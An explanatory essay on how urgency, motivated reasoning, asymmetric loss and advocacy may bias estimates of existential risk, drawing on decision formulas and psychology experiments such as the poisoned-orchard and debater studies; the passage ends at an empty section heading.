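# Urgency and motivated reasoning in warnings about existential risk

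## What would it mean for urgency to distort an argument?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His examples include nuclear war, engineered pathogens and badly programmed superintelligent machines. A conventional world war, however horrible, does not qualify, because humanity could eventually recover from it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that humanity will die out at some point anyway, if only because the universe will run down, so what makes extinction a catastrophe is that it comes early.

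People who warn of existential risks usually believe that the stakes could not be higher, that little time remains, and that action can still help. Urgency here means the combination of these beliefs. Critics suspect that it leads people to see more danger than the evidence supports, overstate what they see, and stop listening to anyone who disagrees. Those who warn have similar suspicions about people who dismiss the risks. The argument often shifts from the danger to the people describing it because neither side can simply wait for the outcome, which might leave nobody alive to check the forecasts.

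Urgency distorts an argument when it shifts a stated probability, a standard of evidence or the treatment of dissent in a way the evidence does not warrant. Apocalyptic framing presents a danger as total, near and decisive, usually with a short time left to avert it, but this does not make a claim false. An astronomer who announces that a large asteroid will strike in eight months, and that a rocket launched by March might deflect it, is using apocalyptic framing, but the warning is not distorted if the calculated orbit is correct. The framing can also be optimistic. *Introduction—A Common Structure* describes a climate narrative that uses the possible end of the world to mobilise support, and that counts as optimistic because people can still avoid the worst.

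### Wanting to be right and wanting an answer

The usual explanation for such a shift is motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion a person wants or needs and not only by the evidence. In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), the psychologist Ziva Kunda distinguished between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. Both influence which beliefs and rules of inference people use. People with an accuracy goal use the ones they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the ones most likely to produce the conclusion they want.

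People who complain that others "care too much to think straight" confuse wanting an accurate answer with wanting a particular one. Researchers typically create an accuracy goal by making a wrong judgment matter more, without making any one conclusion more attractive. Kunda concluded that people then tend to reason more carefully, so on her account high stakes alone encourage care. Someone who thinks human survival depends on whether a technology is dangerous has a very strong reason to get the question right.

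Bias also requires a reason to prefer one answer. An advocate may have several, such as years already spent on the cause, a salary, friends who share the view, or the wish not to have frightened people for nothing. A sceptic may have a salary too, or shares in the company under criticism, or plans for retirement. Kunda noted that the goal of being accurate helps only if people have a better method available and recognise it as better. Both conditions are hard to meet when the event in question has never happened.

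People with a directional goal still try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they come to believe what they want, in Kunda's phrase, "only to the extent that reason permits". The bias lies in how they search for evidence. They recall facts that support the conclusion they want, and they may ask hostile questions about an unwelcome study (is the method faulty? is the researcher incompetent?) and fail to notice that with a different goal they would have remembered different facts. A distorted warning is therefore normally sincere, so the speaker's belief in it is little evidence that it is undistorted.

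Motives also have the most room to distort an argument where the evidence is thinnest, as it is in much of the dispute over AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to write, treats the evidence on some harms, such as those from AI-generated media, as robust, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) analyses the arguments of guests on a long-running interview podcast and finds that opponents on existential risk differed mainly over forecasts and causal claims. Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agreed on the current state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagreed about matters such as how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from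 a failure. The paper makes no claim about anyone's motives, but for both men, these disputed premises are the ones that present facts constrain least.

An argument can be distorted without any motive. Bostrom suggested that people have a "good-story bias", overrating dramatic scenarios because films and novels make them familiar, and underrating dull ones. He thought correcting for it might raise the total estimate of existential risk, because people underrate scenarios that would make poor films, such as sudden extinction without heroes.

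### Belief and decision

How likely a disaster is and what to do about it are different questions, and a good deal of the trouble comes from answering one with the other. A simple rule keeps them apart:

act if p × L × r > C

Here p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the action would remove, and C is the cost of acting, in the same units as the loss.

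If there is a 1% chance that all 8 billion people die, the expected loss is 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80 million lives. A $1 billion programme that removed a hundredth of that risk would save 800,000 lives in expectation, at $1,250 each. For someone who puts the chance of disaster at one in 10,000, the expected saving is 8,000 lives at $125,000 each, still a bargain by the standards of rich countries. At one in a million, it is 80 lives at $12.5 million each, and whether the programme is worth funding begins to depend on the details.

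At no point in this exercise did the size of the loss change the probability. Rearranging the rule makes the point plainer: act if p > C / (L × r). High stakes lower the probability a person needs in order to act. They do nothing to the probability a person has. Bostrom kept the two apart in his own paper. He thought it misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%, and then remarked that even about 1% would merit very serious attention. A critic who demolished the 25% would have refuted a forecast and left most of the policy argument standing. An advocate who reasons that the stakes are too high to assume anything but the worst has made the opposite slip and moved L into p. (A forecaster for whom an underestimate costs more than an overestimate may also shade a number upwards on purpose, which is a decision reported as if it were a belief.)

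The rule also helps with an apparent conflict about standards of evidence. *Climate tipping points* (Lenton, Rockström and colleagues, 2019) argued that a serious risk assessment must consider evidence of a global climate tipping point, a threshold beyond which change becomes abrupt or irreversible, however limited our understanding of it. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (Russell Seitz, 2016) holds the scientists who warned of nuclear winter (severe cooling caused by smoke from burning cities) to the principle that apocalyptic predictions require "higher standards of evidence" than claims with less at stake. Both can be right, because a modest p is enough to make a catastrophe worth taking seriously, and an estimate of p on which so much action may depend deserves more checking than an ordinary one.

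Distortion can enter the rule through r and C as easily as through p. A campaigner with a sober view of the danger may still exaggerate what a remedy would achieve, or forget what it would cost. And if L includes all the people who might ever live, it becomes so large that the rule recommends action for almost any p. Bostrom's list of possible disasters includes the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity may unknowingly be living. A rule that recommends action on everything on that list doesn't help anyone choose among the dangers, so people have to choose by the quality of the evidence for each p.

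### What a short deadline changes

Time enters separately. Lenton and colleagues define an emergency as

E = p × D × τ / T

The first two terms are risk as insurers understand it, probability times damage. The other two are the time a response takes (τ) and the time left to avoid the bad outcome (T). In this formula, "urgency" means only the ratio τ/T, a narrower sense than the one above. Suppose the valley below a damaged dam takes six hours to evacuate. If the dam cannot fail for another 60 hours, the ratio is 0.1. If it could fail in seven, the ratio is about 0.86 and the emergency is more than eight times as acute, even though the probability that the dam fails is the same.

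Once τ exceeds T, people have lost control of the outcome, as Lenton and colleagues note. E still climbs as T shrinks, while r in the decision rule drops towards zero, which makes the formula an odd guide to action. They thought climate tipping might already be near that point, with possibly almost no time left and a reaction time of 30 years at best. They added that people might still control how fast the damage builds up, which would keep r above zero.

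A short deadline legitimately changes the value of waiting. If a five-year research programme would show whether a danger is real, and the danger cannot arrive for 20 years, there is a good case for waiting for the result. If the danger could arrive in three years, the result may come too late, and people must decide on what they know now. The current evidence is the same in both cases, so it supports the same probability that the danger is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

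A short deadline can justify a higher probability of catastrophe only because less time may mean fewer safeguards are in place when the danger arrives. That causal claim needs an argument, and the forecast behind the deadline needs its own support. Kunda reported that time pressure exaggerates several of the biases that an accuracy goal reduces, so a person under a deadline may reason worse even without wanting a particular answer.

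### Where distortion can enter

Distortion can enter at four places, and it helps to know which one a critic has in mind.

One thing urgency could distort is private belief, meaning what a person actually thinks the odds are. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) quotes a documentary trailer in which a speaker mentions knowing people working on AI risk "who don't expect their children to make it to high school". The sincerity of such a belief is not evidence of whether it is well founded.

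People's public statements can differ from what they believe. During the 2019 climate strikes, campaigners attributed the line "we have 12 years" to the UN's climate science body, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Myles Allen, a lead author of the relevant IPCC report, called the slogan misleading in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (2019). The report found that emissions fall to around half their present level by 2030 in scenarios with a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C, but it did not identify a sudden threshold at that date.

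A group can also look biased because of who joins it and who is heard, even if no member has ever distorted a judgment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues, who found a close-knit AI safety community with outsized influence on policy and some risk of becoming an intellectual monoculture. Suppose 1,000 people honestly estimate some risk, and most land near 5% while 20 land above 50%. If those 20 leave their jobs to campaign and the rest go back to work, every campaigner the public meets will put the risk above 50%. This is a selection effect, which arises from who campaigns, without any change in beliefs. The same effect can occur among people who dismiss the risk, if a company promotes the engineers who were never worried.

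Finally, urgency can distort how dissent is treated. In *Nature* in 2011, Seitz disputed climate scientist Alan Robock's contention that there had been no real scientific debate about nuclear winter. Pressure on dissent can also come from outside a movement. Allen, who supports the climate strikers, complained that as soon as scientists criticise a slogan, opponents use their words to dismiss the whole issue. That gives sympathetic experts a reason to keep quiet, and slogans they don't criticise can last a long time.

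### Inflation or deflation

There are two competing hypotheses about the direction of the error. The first is that urgency inflates estimates of risk. A person who has given up a career to prevent a disaster has some need to believe that the disaster is likely. High estimates attract donors and reporters, and colleagues who share the alarm will offer new reasons for it and few against it. The biased search that Kunda described can then inflate the person's estimate without any dishonesty.

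On the other account, people play down the danger because it is so unwelcome. Kunda's closing examples include people who play down the early symptoms of skin cancer and may die as a result. Bostrom attributed part of the neglect of existential risk to an aversion to thinking seriously about a depressing topic. If this is right, the distorted estimates are the ordinary, comfortable ones, and the people who sound alarmed may simply be those who have looked at the risk. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) traces motivated reasoning and groupthink in the AI debate to vested interests, mostly financial, but these could distort estimates in either direction, since people are paid both to build the technology and to warn about it.

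The same facts often fit either hypothesis. When the IPCC introduced the idea of climate tipping points, about two decades before Lenton and colleagues wrote, it considered them likely only above 5°C of warming. Its 2018 and 2019 reports suggested that the world could cross some of them between 1°C and 2°C. This change could be read as the correction of an early, comfortable assumption or as a slip in standards as alarm spread, but the simplest explanation is that researchers learned more.

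Distortion is even harder to identify in the debate over nuclear winter. Martin (1988), in *Nuclear winter*, judged that political interests had probably influenced how much attention scientists gave the effect, some assumptions in the models, and the criticisms of those models. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, found that scientists were still divided after the US National Academies published a new study in June 2025. Because both sides had motives and scientists have not agreed on an answer, there is no accepted result against which to measure either side's distortion. A motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, but it does not show which side is right.

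Both hypotheses could also be true of different people. A small movement might exaggerate the danger while most of the public underestimates it. The two errors may not be the same size, so there would be no particular reason to think that the midpoint between a campaigner's 50% and a sceptic's 0.1% is correct.

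## Does a worse outcome seem more likely?

The simplest version of the inflation hypothesis is that a terrible outcome might seem more likely merely because it is terrible, even to someone with no career invested in the risk, no donors and no alarmed friends. Psychologists call this the severity effect, and they test for it by holding the evidence fixed and changing only what is at stake. The same method can detect wishful thinking, where people judge an outcome less likely because it is unwelcome or more likely because it is welcome. Experimenters have found both effects under different conditions, and people who warn of extinction meet some of the conditions for each.

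### When a high number is the cheaper mistake

*From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights* (Weber, 1994) argues that a severity effect need not involve any error of perception or reasoning. People who estimate an uncertain quantity know that they may be wrong, and being wrong in one direction often does more harm than being wrong in the other, which is called asymmetric loss. Someone who underestimates their chance of skin cancer may skip the check-up that would have saved them, while someone who overestimates it only sits through a few unnecessary check-ups. It is therefore sensible to lean toward the less harmful error.

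Suppose a scientist thinks there is a 60% chance that some risk is 1%, a 30% chance that it is 5% and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Her median estimate is 1% and her mean is 4.1% (0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 20). A minister asks her for a single figure, and she believes that each percentage point of underestimate does 19 times as much harm as a point of overestimate. The expected harm from each answer, measured in points of overestimate, is as follows.

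| Figure she reports | Cost from overestimating | Cost from underestimating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (her median) | 0 | 58.9 | 58.9 |
| 4.1% (her mean) | 1.9 | 35.3 | 37.2 |
| 5% | 2.4 | 28.5 | 30.9 |
| 20% | 15.9 | 0 | 15.9 |

Her best answer is 20%, although she thinks there is a 90% chance that the true risk is 5% or less. When the loss grows in proportion to the error, the best answer is always a percentile of the person's beliefs, and the ratio of the penalties for guessing too low and too high determines which one. Here it is 19/(19 + 1), the 95th percentile.

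The same arithmetic can also lower an estimate. An engineer might share her beliefs exactly but consider an overestimate 19 times as bad as an underestimate, because it would mean a cancelled product. That engineer should report the 5th percentile, which is 1%. Their figures differ by a factor of 20, although they agree completely about the danger.

The scientist's 20% causes a problem when someone else uses it to make a decision. The decision rule already multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so the probability should be the scientist's mean. A minister who takes the 20% for the scientist's belief will count the severity twice and value the risk at nearly five times what the scientist thinks it is.

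Weber suggested that people start from a first guess and imagine other values it might take, rather than doing this calculation in their heads. Fear of an underestimate would then make them imagine more high values. Her review includes an experiment by Birnbaum and Stegner in which people saw several valuations of a used car and judged its true price. Those acting for a buyer gave more weight to the low valuations and those acting for a seller to the high ones, though the true price should not depend on whom they were acting for. In Weber's illustration, a buyer and a seller both see valuations of $2,300 from a mechanic and $1,800 from an uncle who likes to fix his own cars. Both trust the mechanic more, and to the same degree, but the buyer arrives at $2,025 and the seller at $2,275.

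### The poisoned orchard

Outside the laboratory, severity is hard to separate from rarity because very bad events are mostly rarer than mildly bad ones. People also tend to overestimate low frequencies of any kind, so radiographers who overestimate the chance that a shadow on an image is a malignant tumour may be doing so because such tumours are rare, not because they are dreadful. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by showing the probability on screen.

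Online volunteers looked at three grids of 2,236 cells, each cell representing an apple tree. Grey trees bore good fruit and yellow trees bore bad fruit. One group read that the bad apples were merely sour. The other read that a pesticide had made them fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter kept picking apples despite his warnings. For each grid, everyone estimated the chance that the daughter, choosing at random, would pick a bad apple. The share of yellow trees was under 5% in one grid, exactly 50% in another and over 90% in the third. There were too many cells to count quickly, but the correct answer was visible in each grid and was the same for both groups.

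*Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), a doctoral thesis, reports three studies of this effect. In the first, which kept 73 people after exclusions, the poison group gave higher estimates, and severity accounted for about 9% of the variation between people. That share was 4% in an exact repeat with 100 people, and 2% in a version with new colours and proportions, which kept 227 people. The reported statistics imply an average gap of about five percentage points in the first study and about three in the other two. The effect is small and shrank after the first study, but it is odd that it exists at all, because these people had no connection with the orchard and could see the answer in front of them.

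Harris then changed the story and no longer found the effect. In the new version, a bomber low on fuel has to release its bomb over a landscape with a river running through it. The bomb explodes if it lands on the ground but does no harm if it lands in the river. Some volunteers read that the ground was a crowded city, and others that it was empty fields. In two studies, with 61 and 110 people, the prospect of killing everyone in a city made no detectable difference to the estimates.

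Harris attributed the difference to control. The farmer could still do something to keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an estimate that was too low might lead to her death. The bomber had no decision left to make, so a wrong estimate could not hurt anyone and there was no asymmetric loss. To test this, Harris gave 192 people the poison story with one of two additions. One group read that the farmer had already tried every feasible step. The other read that he was considering an electric fence, which might itself injure the girl, and wanted the estimate to help him decide. The second group gave higher estimates, by about three points on average, except for the grid in which nearly every tree was poisonous.

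A last study, which asked 205 people about debris falling from training aircraft, gave weaker support. Harris's account predicts that severity matters only when someone can act on the estimate, but the interaction between severity and control was not significant. The four averages did fit the predicted pattern (r = .22). That test is lenient, because the averages could also have fit the pattern if severity and control had each raised the estimates separately.

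Fear alone does not explain these results well. People usually feel more afraid when they have no control, so fear should have raised estimates most when the farmer had run out of options, but the opposite happened. The studies also leave unclear whether the story changed what volunteers believed or only what they said. Volunteers in the fence version were giving advice, so one who thought the chance was about 5% might have told the farmer 10% to get him to put up the fence.

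Either way, the finding is relevant to dangers that people hope to avert. A campaigner who thinks a treaty could prevent extinction is like the farmer, with a decision still open and a far worse penalty for guessing low than for guessing high. Someone who believes humanity is doomed whatever it does is like the bomber. On the asymmetric-loss account, only the campaigner has a reason to raise the estimate, so a critic who wants to explain away a fatalist's 99% has to find another cause.

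### What people hear in "a slight chance"

Most warnings reach the public in words rather than numbers. Weber and Denis Hilton asked people what probability they would assign to a doctor's phrase such as "slight chance". Most gave a higher number for a slight chance of stomach trouble than for a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is much more common. But among people who thought they were equally likely to get either, skin cancer got the higher number.

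Later results were less consistent. Harris pointed out that severity reliably raised numerical estimates in only four of Weber and Hilton's medical scenarios, the same four in which the patient had a decision to make. The effect was unreliable when the doctor only predicted an ulcer or a bout of influenza at an annual check-up. This pattern fits the idea that control matters, but politeness may also play a part. Doctors often soften bad news, so a patient who hears that a serious illness is "possible" may reasonably conclude that the doctor means something stronger. The patient's estimate is then higher because of a correct guess about what the doctor meant, and the patient's reasoning about the illness may be sound.

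Professionals do something similar when they choose words for likelihood. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports two studies of weather forecasters in Southeast Asia, who issued warnings on a grid with one axis for severity and another for likelihood. The forecasters placed severe impacts in a higher likelihood category than minor ones, even when the researchers had given them the same numerical probability for both. They had no need to convey severity through the likelihood category, since the grid had a separate axis for it. When the researchers showed them this practice and asked whether they would adopt it, most chose the alternative, and they seem not to have noticed themselves doing it.

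The effect was inconsistent across countries. In the pilot study, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. It also appeared when forecasters translated other people's warnings back into numbers. The probability a warning conveys can therefore rise twice, once when an expert picks the category and again when a reader interprets it, without anyone intending to exaggerate.

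### Whether any stake will do

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, argued that having a stake in an outcome makes it seem more likely, whether the outcome is good or bad. This is a broader claim than a severity effect. He proposed that the stake excites or alarms people, and that they mistake their arousal for a sign that the event is probable. He supported this with four studies, the last of them on football fans. If he was right, people who care intensely about a catastrophe will overestimate its probability, as will people who care intensely about a technological paradise, and an advocate's passion would itself be evidence of bias.

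De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce Vosgerau's results with either close repeats or variations, and their pooled data favoured no effect. They tested good outcomes, so their findings do not rule out the severity effect for bad ones. Four further studies in Harris's thesis, which used the same kind of visual display, also found that making an outcome attractive did not change its estimated probability.

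People who think the public underestimates danger often rely on a different finding, that most people consider themselves less at risk than average. In a typical study, volunteers rate their own chance of some misfortune on a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely), and the group average is below zero. This looks like wishful thinking, since the members of a group cannot, on average, be less at risk than the group's average.

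Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, explain how people can appear optimistic without being biased. About 6% of people in the UK will develop lung cancer. Suppose everybody knows whether they will, and rates their risk against the average person's on a scale where +3 is the highest answer. The 6% choose +3, and the other 94% cautiously choose −1. The average is 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which a researcher would record as optimism even though everybody is right about their own future. The average is negative because the scale does not go high enough for the 6% to balance the 94%. In five studies that controlled for this and related problems, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism, and in two of them people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. This removes much of the evidence that people are generally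 too optimistic. People may still look away from a threat sometimes, and a different kind of experiment has since found them doing so.

### Looking away from the bad sign

*Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people faced real threats. In the first, volunteers in an Amsterdam laboratory saw a striped patch for 150 milliseconds and said whether it tilted left or right. On each trial, one of the two tilts carried a one-in-three chance of a mild electric shock within the next eight seconds, and which tilt was dangerous varied between trials. The volunteers' answers did not affect whether they were shocked, and accurate answers earned money, so they had nothing to gain by misreporting what they saw.

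Volunteers identified the safe pattern correctly about 72% of the time and the dangerous one about 69%. A person who judged only by the stripes should do equally well on both. The later experiments took place online and replaced the shock with a loss of money.

| Task | Threat | People | Accuracy lost when the pattern meant bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tilted patch | Electric shock | 60 | 4.1 points |
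| One tilted patch | Losing money | 221 | 16.5 points |
| Eight tilted patches in a row | Losing money | 426 | 4.3 points |
| More red dots or more blue? | Losing money | 407 | 8.5 points |
| One tilted patch | Losing money (fifth experiment) | 300 | about 14 points |
| One tilted patch | Failing to gain money (fifth experiment) | 300 | none; about 5 points more accurate |

Across the first four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones. Guessing would give 50%, so a threat reduced people's advantage over guessing by almost a third. In the fifth experiment, shown in the last two rows, both groups faced the same range of earnings. One group started with £16 and could lose 50p at a time, while the other started with nothing and could gain 50p at a time. Only the group facing losses showed wishful thinking, which may be why earlier laboratory studies,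 nearly all of them about gains, had trouble finding it.

Those percentages measure correct answers, not probabilities. In the shock experiment, volunteers also stated how confident they were, which let the researchers calculate the average probability they gave to having seen a dangerous pattern. It was 48.6%, when the true rate was 50%. The volunteers did underestimate the danger, but only slightly, and by less than the gap between the two groups in the orchard.

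The bias grew as the evidence became harder to read. In the shock experiment, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points for the easy and medium tilts and by about 8 for the hardest, and the first four experiments all showed an effect of this kind. When the possible loss went from 10p to £5, people reported more anxiety (4.15 on a five-point scale, up from 3.39), but the bias rose by only 2.7 points, which could easily have been chance. The bias depended much more on whether people could lose something than on how much they could lose, which counts against the argument that extinction must produce enormous denial because it is an enormous loss.

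Engelmann and colleagues expected people to weigh the comfort of a false belief against the money it would lose them, so they thought paying more for correct answers would reduce the bias. They raised the bonus by a factor of up to 200. In the first three experiments, people took longer and said they were concentrating harder, but they remained just as biased. The exception was the dot task, in which volunteers had up to 40 seconds to decide whether 100 dots were mostly red or mostly blue, and could count them. A bigger bonus reduced the bias among those who sometimes counted. The few who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed very little bias whatever the bonus.

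Kunda argued that wanting to be accurate helps only when people have a better method available. That would explain the difference, since only the dot task offered one, which was to count. Many questions about human extinction can't be answered by counting.

So one set of experiments has people overrating a severe danger, and another has people failing to see the signs of one. Control may be what divides them. A comforting belief costs little when no decision depends on it, and Engelmann's volunteers could do nothing about the shock. The orchard volunteers were estimating a danger that somebody could still prevent. But the experiments also differ in whether the threat was real, who would suffer and how plainly people could see the evidence, and none of them varied control while the threat was real. (Nobody had any control in the bomber studies either, and estimates there did not fall. Perhaps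 it is hard to feel much dread on behalf of an imaginary city.)

If control is the explanation, motivated reasoning could affect both sides of the argument about existential risk. Someone who feels powerless to affect the danger has a motive to judge it smaller. If the same person joins a campaign and comes to believe that action could work, they have a motive to judge it larger, and their estimate may rise even though they have learned nothing new about the danger.

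### Too little time to think

Urgency also includes a deadline. In 1996 the psychologists Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster described a need for closure, a desire for any definite answer rather than continued uncertainty. A person with a strong need for closure seizes on an early answer and then holds on to it. Time pressure should strengthen the need, because an unresolved question is most troublesome when somebody has to act on it. On this account, a short deadline would make people in a movement surer of what they already believed and less patient with members who reopen the question.

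The theory gives no reason to expect the early answer to be alarming. A government with a week to decide about a reported danger might seize on reassurance as readily as on alarm. If time pressure distorts the debate over existential risk, it probably does so by hardening first impressions, which differ from person to person.

Direct tests have found weaker effects than the theory predicts. *The effect of clinical experience, judgment task difficulty and time pressure* describes nurses assessing simulated patients, some of them under time pressure. The pressure did not significantly affect their accuracy, their overall confidence, or how well the two matched. It made them more confident about easy cases and less confident about difficult ones. The need for closure could explain the extra confidence in easy cases, but it would also predict extra confidence in difficult ones, where confidence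 fell. The pressure may also have been too mild to matter, since nurses are used to hurrying.

Even a clear effect would be hard to interpret. *Search for Expectancy-Inconsistent Information Reduces Uncertainty Better* notes that a time limit both makes people want an answer and takes away some of the mental capacity they need to find a good one. Either could explain Kunda's observation that time pressure worsens several biases. There is also very little evidence on the kind of judgment at issue here, the probability of an effect given its causes. *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* identifies only one earlier experiment that bears directly on it, which found no relevant effect and may not have put people under real pressure.

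Laboratory deadlines also last only seconds or minutes, whereas a campaigner who expects catastrophe within five years has time to read the literature, commission research and change their mind. The expected date may weigh on them every day, but it does not stop them from thinking a question through.

### From volunteers to advocates

The typical participant in the orchard studies spent less than three minutes on the task. The studies show that severity can affect how likely people judge an outcome to be, but they provide little evidence about people who have worked on one danger for ten years. Those people have had far more opportunity to correct a first impression, but also to organize their lives around it.

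The effect sizes do not carry over either. Engelmann and colleagues warned against using theirs to predict what would happen in any particular application. A shift of three or five percentage points could not account for the gap between a campaigner who says 50% and a sceptic who says 0.1%. Bias could still play a large part in that gap, because Engelmann and colleagues found more of it where the evidence was more ambiguous, and the evidence about extinction is much more ambiguous than the tilt of a stripe.

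The orchard answer scale ran from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, so volunteers could not answer 1% or one in 10,000. Much of the argument about existential risk concerns probabilities this small, where a change from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the expected loss by ten. The scale could not have recorded such a change. We therefore can't tell from the experiments whether severity adds a few points to every estimate, which would far exceed a small estimate, or multiplies it, or affects small estimates in some other way.

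Experimenters also choose at random who reads about the poison and who reads about the sour apples, which removes the selection effect and lets them attribute the difference to the story. Advocates, however, choose their cause, and Engelmann and colleagues found that people differ quite consistently in wishful thinking, with a correlation of around 0.5 between a volunteer's bias in one half of the trials and in the other. A movement that warns of disaster might therefore attract people who find it unusually hard to ignore unpleasant evidence, and its members' estimates would then be higher than the public's because they were less biased. It might equally attract people who see danger everywhere. Experiments with random assignment can't distinguish between these possibilities, because participants don't choose their groups.

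These volunteers also didn't have to defend a figure in public or persuade anyone else to accept it. Advocates do both for a living, and separate experiments have studied how arguing for a position affects the person arguing.

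## Does arguing for a cause change what people believe and say?

People who campaign against a danger usually believed in it before they started. If they rate the risk higher than other people do, campaigning may have raised their estimates, or it may only have attracted people who were already worried. To find out which, researchers need to study people who did not choose the side they argue for, such as competitive debaters, whom organisers assign to sides at random.

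### Arguing for a side drawn by lot

In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments, two of them online. Speakers learned the motion and their side 15 minutes before each debate and could not research the topic. The 19 motions covered subjects such as geoengineering, large technology companies and free movement within the European Union.

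The researchers asked debaters how likely it was that certain statements favorable to one side were true. For a motion regretting free movement, one statement was that over 35% of UK respondents to a 2018 survey thought Europe's passport-free zone had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Debaters also estimated the chance that their side of the motion would win most of the debates in other rooms. This excluded their own debate, so the answer measured their faith in the case and not in their own skill. Finally, they divided some money between two charities, one connected with the motion.

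Before the debaters heard the motions, those who would later argue for and against them gave the same average answers about the facts. After 15 minutes of preparation, the two sides differed by 7.2 percentage points on the facts and 5.9 points on the strength of the case, each favouring the position it had been assigned. Both sides seem to have moved about equally, so a typical debater shifted by three or four points. Donations showed no clear effect before the debate and a small one after it. Everyone knew that the organisers had assigned sides at random, so the gap can't be explained by earlier convictions or by debaters taking their assignment as a hint about which side was right.

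An hour of debate did not close the gap between the two sides. Afterward, they were still 5.1 points apart on the facts and 7.9 points apart on the strength of the case, which the researchers measured again only online. Neither change was statistically significant. Debaters had taken in what their opponents said, since the number of opposing arguments they could think of rose from 2.8 to 3.5. In the online tournaments, about 80% of the post-debate gap on the facts remained the next day.

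Paying for accuracy made no clear difference either. Online debaters could win either €5 or €50, and more accurate answers improved their chance of winning. On the facts, the gap was 7.5 points with the small prize and 8.1 with the large one. On the strength of the case, it fell from 9.0 to 5.0, but that could have been chance. Even with the large prize, debaters had little to gain from being more accurate. The judges, who had no side to defend, did only slightly better on the same questions, and matching their accuracy would have been worth about €2 to a debater.

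Debaters with more than the median years of practice had a smaller gap on the facts (about 4 points, compared with about 10 for the rest), but they were just as biased about the strength of the case. Judges who had to guess the size of the bias in advance came fairly close, so debaters evidently know about this bias in one another but still have it.

Debaters' views shifted partly because they thought of almost one more argument for their own side than for the other. Schwardmann and colleagues estimated that this imbalance accounted for 14% of the shift on the facts and 44% of the shift in confidence. It resembles the biased search that Kunda described, but the debaters also failed to allow for having searched harder on one side when they weighed the arguments they had found.

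It also seems to matter when people learn which side they are on. In a 1995 experiment by Babcock and colleagues, pairs of volunteers took opposite sides in an imaginary lawsuit. Pairs who knew their sides before reading the case disagreed much more about a fair settlement than pairs who read it first. A later repeat of the experiment found an effect about half as large. By analogy, someone who studies a danger and then joins a campaign may judge the evidence more fairly than someone who joins first and studies the danger afterwards.

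The bias may persist because it helps people persuade others. Imperfect Cognitions' *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) describes a laboratory study in which people became more confident about their own test results after learning that they could earn money by convincing others. Raising people's confidence also made them more persuasive. At the tournaments, debaters whose beliefs matched their side scored slightly higher, though that evidence is weak. If conviction does persuade, the most convinced members of an organisation will tend to become its spokespeople, both in campaigns and in the companies those campaigns attack.

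None of this shows how ten years of advocacy affects a person. Debaters change sides from round to round, while a campaigner defends the same position for years, often among colleagues who share it. The effect might grow over time or level off after the first week. The average effect at the tournaments was about a fifth of the average in earlier laboratory studies, possibly because those studies used more divisive subjects or because journals are more likely to publish large effects.

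### When belief seems like a duty

Tournament debaters argue to win, whereas people who warn of extinction mostly think they are doing good, and may excuse a bias in themselves they would condemn in a salesman.

*Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief* (Cusimano and Lombrozo, 2020) reports three studies of how people think beliefs ought to be formed. In one example, a person's friend is accused of a crime and the evidence points to guilt, but loyalty seems to require believing in the friend's innocence. Across a range of everyday cases, participants thought moral considerations could justify believing something the evidence did not support. They required less evidence for a belief that would do good than for one that might do harm. Sometimes they treated the good itself as a justification and advised other people to hold a poorly supported belief.

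The decision rule allows people to act on weaker evidence when the stakes are high, but the participants in these studies believed claims on weaker evidence.

With existential risk, a sense of duty could push estimates in either direction. People may feel responsible for taking a danger seriously, or for not frightening young people about their future. Cusimano and Lombrozo tested neither possibility. Cusimano also warned, in PsyPost's *People think that others ought to believe what would be morally beneficial*, that the studies show what people approve of, not how they reason. People might approve of a biased belief in others and still try to avoid one themselves. But the title of the follow-up by Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, indicates that people also approve of the bias in themselves. If people can notice the bias and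 approve of it, pointing it out to an advocate may change little.

### Errors in a righteous direction

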